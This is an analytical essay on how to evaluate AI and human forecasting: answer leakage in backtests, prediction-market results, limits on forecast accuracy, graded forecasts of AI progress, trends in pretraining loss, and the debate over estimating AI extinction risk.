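The choice of questions can reveal the answers. One dataset contained only questions that had resolved by early 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Nobody could have confirmed a "no" until 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that dataset, and at least 10% of another, could be answered this way without forecasting. Questions written after an event from news reports are often too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body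 in a bin on a particular block in Detroit.

Web searches also leak later information, even when they return only old pages, because search engines use later data to rank those pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with Covid-19.

The model itself may have read about the outcome in training. Suppose its honest forecast would be h, and the leaked text moves it a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome y. The error shrinks from (h − y) to (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score becomes

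(1 − w)² × (h − y)²

If an honest forecast gives an event a 40% chance and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09. As Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, moving halfway to the correct answer produces three-quarters of the possible false gain.

Researchers usually check whether a model has already seen the answers by comparing its scores on events before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after training ended, so no model could have seen the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, because a model knows more about the period close to its training. They recommend looking for a sudden change in scores exactly at the cut-off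 date, or comparing the model with another that can't have seen the answers. With these methods they found no significant leakage at the cut-off in five models that the usual check would have flagged, so careful tests on past events can still be informative.

### Profits on prediction markets

Making money against other traders seems a harder test, because copying the price earns nothing. Alexander met one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but both figures are self-reported.

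If every bet were fair, a trader would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying a stake 57,000-fold. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the success of a trader named in advance. It is more plausible for a trader who was noticed because of the profit, since those who lost their $35 have no reason to talk about it. Profit can also come from speed, as when a program reads an announcement seconds before the price moves and earns money with hardly any forecasting.

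General-purpose models lost money in the most open test so far. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six of them $10,000 each and let them trade on their own from 12 January to 9 March 2026. They lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi and an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they traded for only the last four weeks. The models dated from around the end of 2025, had basic tools, and were well behind the specialised systems of late 2026.

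Even a good forecaster can lose money by trading on its estimates. Suppose a market correctly prices an event at 40%, and a model's estimates are sometimes 30% and sometimes 50%. The model trades only when it disagrees with the price, which is when it is wrong, and it pays a fee each time. Results also depend on the rules for when to trade and how much to stake. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed past markets with the forecaster held fixed and found that better trading rules materially improved the results. Profit and loss are therefore a noisy measure of accuracy, and can make a forecaster look better or worse than it is.

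### Why a tie doesn't reveal the ceiling

Even if AI and the best human forecasters are now equally accurate, that is little evidence of how much either could improve. A perfect forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.081 on events whose true chances were all about 9% or 91%. A poor forecaster would get the same score on entirely predictable events if the forecasts were typically off by 28 percentage points. In the second case, better forecasting could remove nearly all of the error.

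The tie may also arise because people and bots read the same news and see the same prices. The Pros can use AI too, and de Neufville says that top forecasters already do, so some recent comparisons are between AI and people using AI. As in the Fragile Families Challenge, similar scores alone can't show whether the limit comes from the available data or from the unpredictability of the world.

Accuracy at different horizons would be more informative. An evaluator could ask the same kinds of question a week, a month, a year and three years ahead, and record the horizon at which each forecaster stops beating a simple rule. If next year's systems are as good at 60 days as this year's are at 30, accuracy is still some way from its limit. Meteorologists measure their progress this way, and Tetlock made a similar comparison between forecasts 300 days ahead and forecasts 100 days ahead. ForecastBench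 already collects forecasts on its database questions for up to eight dates. But its human baseline dates from July 2024, so evaluators can't yet use it to compare people with AI five years ahead, where Tetlock's experts had little skill.

The simple rule used for comparison has to be a good one. Bastani and colleagues compare scores with 0.25, the result of always answering 50%, and by that measure the superforecasters achieve 68% of the possible improvement. If only a fifth of the questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who knew just that base rate could score 0.16 by always answering 20%, and the superforecasters would achieve 49% of the possible improvement over that score. For market questions, the market price is an even stricter baseline.

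Continued gains would also be evidence about the ceiling. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models improve by 0.016 a year. At that rate a score of 0.081 would reach zero in about five years, which can't happen if any of the events involve real chance, so the trend has to flatten. If it flattens while models keep improving at other tasks, the score at that point will be a rough estimate of the ceiling for those questions and the information available. The Institute says that ForecastBench has not reached that point. Metaculus's change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to distinguish a plateau from slow progress (p = 0.784), and a score relative to the Pros would not show progress that both sides made equally.

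Good calibration isn't enough to show that an AI system forecasts well either, because forecasts that only repeat base rates are also well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of about one million questions from four platforms, forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

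### Questions that remain hard or untested

The evidence for parity comes mostly from short-range questions with a clear answer. ForecastBench has so far used only yes/no questions. Bots in the spring Metaculus tournament did best against the Pros on numerical questions (3.47) and worst on multiple-choice questions (−5.02), though there were only nine multiple-choice questions.

Conditional questions are about how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win an election. They matter more than ordinary questions to anyone choosing a policy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought it had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.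 Testing is slow because a conditional forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true. If the conditions have a 10% chance on average, an evaluator needs about 1,000 questions to score 100.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a policymaker what effect a choice would have. A weak economy could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a downturn would be more likely after a Democratic win even if the party had done nothing to cause it. No one can observe what would have happened under the other party. The Institute is therefore testing AI on a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. Replaying the same position many times would also give the true chance of each outcome, and so the exact ceiling on forecast accuracy, but only for the game.

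Long-range questions have the opposite difficulty, since their answers arrive too late to be useful. Alexander also put his question about colds to Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%. FutureSearch's system had given 7%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three could draw on much the same published material, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. A funder who needs to know before 2040 could ask the same systems about earlier steps, such as whether a preventive nasal spray will enter a large trial by 2029, and give less weight to the long-range forecast if the systems do badly on those.

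## Judging forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Governments and companies also need forecasts of AI, for example to decide when to regulate it or how many power stations to build. If much of the future depends on chance, even a very capable AI may do little better than people at tasks that require foresight. Forecasts of AI progress can also fail as other social forecasts do, because that progress depends on the combined actions of companies, investors and governments.

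### The argument for a ceiling

Kapoor told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that his doubts about AI began with his doctoral research on how poorly it predicts social outcomes, including the civil-war studies. In April 2025 he and Narayanan drew a wider conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for Knight Columbia. Machines easily beat people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like that. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits how far error can be reduced, and people are already "essentially near that limit". For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

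Chance almost certainly sets some minimum on error, but it is much harder to show that the best human forecasters are already close to it, because a forecaster's score gives only an upper limit on irreducible error. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate the minimum in their essay, and they admit that their prediction is imprecise because they don't know how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

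The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon far exceeds human abilities. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that someone looking for the best possible forecaster would have picked a professional pundit in 1980, a single superforecaster in 2010 and a team of superforecasters in 2020, and that each guess would have been too low. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left to improve. The history of forecasting is a good reason to distrust any claim that the current best is the limit, but it can't show how far away the limit is.

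### Small advantages and the power to act

Even if the room for improvement is small, a small advantage can be worth a lot to someone who uses it often. Suppose a market prices a long series of unrelated events at 50%, and a trader knows that the true chance is 55%. Her expected Brier score is 0.2475 and the market's is 0.25. If she stakes a tenth of her money each time, at even odds, the average growth in the logarithm of her wealth per bet is

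0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005

After 1,000 bets, the forecaster would typically have about 150 times her starting money. A contest would need about 1,500 questions to distinguish her reliably from the market. A contest with 100 questions could therefore report a tie between forecasters whose results in practice would be very different.

Real traders pay fees, and their own trades move prices against them. Many important decisions also don't repeat. A government that used the same advantage in ten decisions about war or peace would gain about 5% by this arithmetic. The argument therefore works for trading, advertising or stock control, and much less well for grand strategy.

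An agent can also succeed without forecasting well if it can steer events. A driver doesn't need to predict every bend an hour ahead, because she can see each one and turn the wheel. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to gain this kind of influence, first by speeding up research inside AI companies and later by helping to change the rules that slow them down. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. If officials adopted an AI system's advice on tariffs, the system's developers could forecast the tariffs better than any outside expert, because the advice would have helped cause them, much as a bank's forecast can help cause a default.

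Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability and power are different things. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that people can keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. Some evidence about persuasion supports them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted in 2021 that AI would shift people's political views and now thinks he was "probably just wrong about this". At this point, the dispute depends on how much authority people will give AI systems and whether they could take it back, rather than on irreducible error.

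### What the 2026 contests change

The best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI when Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, and by summer 2026 AI had roughly caught up. This is consistent with their prediction, which allowed for AI matching people. A stronger sceptical view has not held up. In 2025 de Neufville thought that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He dropped that view in August 2026, partly because the models had started to solve important open problems in mathematics.

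The results also fit the AI Futures Project's view, since AI closed a large gap in just over a year. A plateau in AI's forecasting scores would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and a clear AI lead on several hundred new geopolitical questions would be strong evidence against it.

They could still say that the fair opponent is a person who uses AI. Their essay argues that AI isn't more intelligent in any useful sense than people acting with its help. If so, an AI system could win only if people made its forecasts worse. This can happen, since combinations of people and AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. An organiser could test this by giving the same questions to AI alone, to teams without AI, and to teams with it, and saying beforehand how large a lead would count as meaningful.

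Whatever the result, it would apply only to tasks where chance matters. Chance plays no part in whether a theorem is true. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, including one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. A limit on how well elections can be forecast is therefore poor evidence of a limit on how well AI can prove theorems or write software.

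### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Todd also compared recent forecasts of AI, including his own, with what happened. The table combines some of his results with Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of their own scenario, *AI 2027*, published in February 2026 as *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, here 80%.

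| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
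| AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 (*AI 2027*) | October 2025 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

Todd's forecasts for the two test scores were already higher than most. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Forecasters kept underestimating progress in mathematics in 2026. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters that summer gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and AI solved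 one in September. He calls AI progress a forecasting anomaly, though some experts he spoke to doubt there is anything to explain.

These misses are weaker evidence of a general fault than you might expect from their number. One unexpectedly fast year of AI progress raises scores in mathematics and programming and brings in revenue, so several misses can have the same cause, as with the Senate races. Todd also chose which forecasts to review.

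He attributes his misses to two errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent speed-up would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend held. He also thought about test scores in percentage points, when the odds, p/(1 − p), are a better scale. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, and so does going from 10% to 20%. If progress multiplies the odds by about that factor each year, a forecast that 10% will become 12% is far too low.

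*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, though it was fairly close. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75% after more data arrived in July 2026. The estimate depends on the method, with averages over categories giving 58% to 66% and the median over individual predictions giving 84%. Progress on METR's time horizon ran at 104% of the pace of the intended trajectory but only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

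Bold public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and counted one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human, both by the end of 2025. The site selects attention-getting predictions, and it counts a forecast that comes true six months late as "missed", the same as one that never comes true.

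The direction of the error has also changed over the decades. In 1963, the AI pioneer John McCarthy started a project to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, according to a history by Open Philanthropy. By contrast, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey of 352 experts about 32 milestones and concludes that, six years on, they had got the overall pace "just right". Moving every AI forecast earlier because recent ones were too slow would assume that the latest bias is permanent.

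### Which trends to trust

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes the two ways people usually forecast AI. They extend past trends in what AI can do, or they reason from how hard a task should be, given the resources of the human brain and the available training data. The second approach still needs trends, because it requires a forecast of when companies will have enough computing power.

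A common measure is effective compute, which is the product of four factors:

spending × computing power per dollar × length of the training run × efficiency of the algorithms

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* describes a later check that found two well-known forecasts of this kind had both underestimated yearly growth. Small errors in each factor compound quickly. If a forecaster sets the yearly growth of each of the four factors at 1/1.2 of its true value, the forecast of total growth will be too low by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, after one year and about 38 after five.

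Trends in AI's abilities have been useful too, but their pace can change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index, which combines many tests, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every seven months, which is just over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the later doubling time at 3.5 months, which would mean more than tenfold growth a year, but says this pace may be temporary. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up, but several curves fitted each measure well, so the researchers could not establish an exact growth rate.

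The measures aren't fully independent either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a point on a capability index isn't a fixed amount of ability, and suggests that a flaw shared by the tests, rather than a real change, could have made two indices change slope at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the leading model's score began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models sped up, while Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. If each company speeds up once, when it adopts a new training method, the two accelerations so far are no reason to expect a third.

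### The jump in pretraining loss

The clearest recent test of trend-following is a measure called pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives probability pᵢ to the piece that really came next, the loss is

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln(pᵢ)

so lower is better. By the standard scaling laws, loss falls towards a floor as computing power C grows:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

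If companies multiply their computing power by the same factor each year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage each year. The loss should therefore fall by less each year.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In the usual units, the typical probability the models gave to the right answer rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

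Researchers disagree about whether this pace will continue. In *gw's Shortform*, a user called gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then released the accumulated improvements at once. This fits Mowshowitz's (2026) observation, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the way OpenAI measured loss created the bend, since the test sample was small and the company had changed how it cuts text into pieces. Mowshowitz doubts that the measurement explains the bend.

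Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. METR found that two broad capability indices show no bend to match the one in loss, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesise that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

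People could also decide to end the trend in loss. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree not to train models beyond certain levels of loss until they can monitor them better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support such a limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but warn that companies could comply while still building more capable systems.

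### Outcomes that depend on choices

Investment, law and adoption have been harder to forecast than AI test scores, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Most observers failed to foresee the popularity of AI companions, and the AI manipulation of elections that many called imminent has not materialised. Nardo finds a similar pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that would write notes to themselves and then act as agents, but he also expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks, which hasn't happened. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but they still compete.

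Adoption also explains why a well-known forecast about a profession failed. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon do the job better. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. A forecaster could have been right about the software's accuracy and still wrong about the jobs, because hospitals also had to decide what the software would do and who would be responsible for mistakes.

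Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of delay to be normal. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that the pace will depend on the most eager users, especially AI companies themselves. So far, revenue is consistent with that reply, while the economy-wide figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Forecasters therefore need to predict AI's abilities, spending and use separately.

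### Probabilities of events that have never happened

A forecast that AI will cause human extinction can't be checked against a trend, and nobody can score it afterwards. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

- **From past cases.** Insurers use earlier accidents by similar drivers. No earlier event resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
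- **From a model of how the event happens.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of AI progress and how governments will control it.
- **From a forecaster's judgement.** A good record on other questions might earn trust, but it may not carry over to this one.

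In a months-long tournament in 2022, participants tried to persuade each other of their forecasts, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The highest quarter of experts gave 12% or more, and the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who matches her except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion questions to tell reliably from their Brier scores who was better.

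The number of questions needed depends heavily on the design of the test. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck in the outcomes affects them equally, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. If an evaluator asks only about events with true chances below 1%, about 800 would be enough. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance will expect about five of them to happen, and almost certainly none will. Evaluators can therefore detect when forecasters greatly exaggerate rare risks. They still can't show that a forecaster who is good at predicting rare floods or bank failures is also good at predicting AI catastrophe, and this is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

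The AI Futures Project answers that other accepted risks have the same weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a risk that people can estimate, unlike AI catastrophe. Yet on Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and a quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters also once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. The AI Futures Project adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed a Covid-19 pandemic as speculative because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China. It acknowledges that the AI case is harder. Covid-19 is also a selective example, because other feared disasters did not happen.

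Refusing to state a number doesn't avoid the judgement, since a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk is too small to matter. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* adds that stated probabilities let people check later who was right, at least about the steps towards a catastrophe. One way to use this is to split the estimate:

P(catastrophe) = P(very powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if AI is very powerful)

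Evaluators can partly judge forecasts of the first factor by scoring predictions of test results and time horizons. Superforecasters have predicted slower progress on these than occurred. If their low overall estimates relied on slow progress, that is a reason to give those estimates less weight. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the second factor, and forecasters may disagree about it just as much.

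A decision may also not need a precise probability. In an invented example, a safety measure would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. It is worth paying for if

probability > cost / (0.1 × $10 trillion)

If the policy costs $1 billion, the threshold is 0.1%, and both the median expert (3%) and the median superforecaster (0.38%) would approve it. If it costs $10 billion, the threshold is 1%, and only the expert would. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that improve resilience against many kinds of harm, which is sensible partly because such policies are worth having even if the estimated risk is low. Their demand for better justification is much more convincing for measures that are expensive or restrict people's freedom.

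### Reading a dated forecast

Someone who reads that AI will reach some ability by a certain year can check five things before acting on it.

1. **What exactly would settle it?** Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters gave a 95% chance by 2040. Its definition depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI could pass that test without being able to run a laboratory, so the number is of little use to somebody planning for the second event.

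2. **Which past cases support it?** Find out whether the forecast extends a measured trend or assumes a decision by a company or government. For a trend, ask how long it has lasted and whether the forecaster used the recent slope or the older one, as Todd had to. If it is about jobs or laws, look at how long institutions took to adopt earlier tools.

3. **How did this forecaster do on similar questions?** Skill at elections hasn't carried over to AI progress. Look at every forecast the person made, including the dull ones, and check whether the errors ran in one direction. METR reports that AI abilities are also getting harder to measure, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, so recent scores may be less reliable than older ones.

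4. **How wide is the range?** Ask for the years by which the forecaster gives a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A single year can mislead. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% evenly over the next 20 years, 2027 is the most likely year but the even-odds date is around 2035. *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely timeline, which was earlier than their even-odds date.

5. **What would change it, and when?** A useful forecast names something observable in the coming months. If OpenAI's next few models reduce loss at the old rate, that would support the backlog explanation and a later date. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate, the explanation is in trouble and the date should move earlier. A planner can write down now what she would do in each case.
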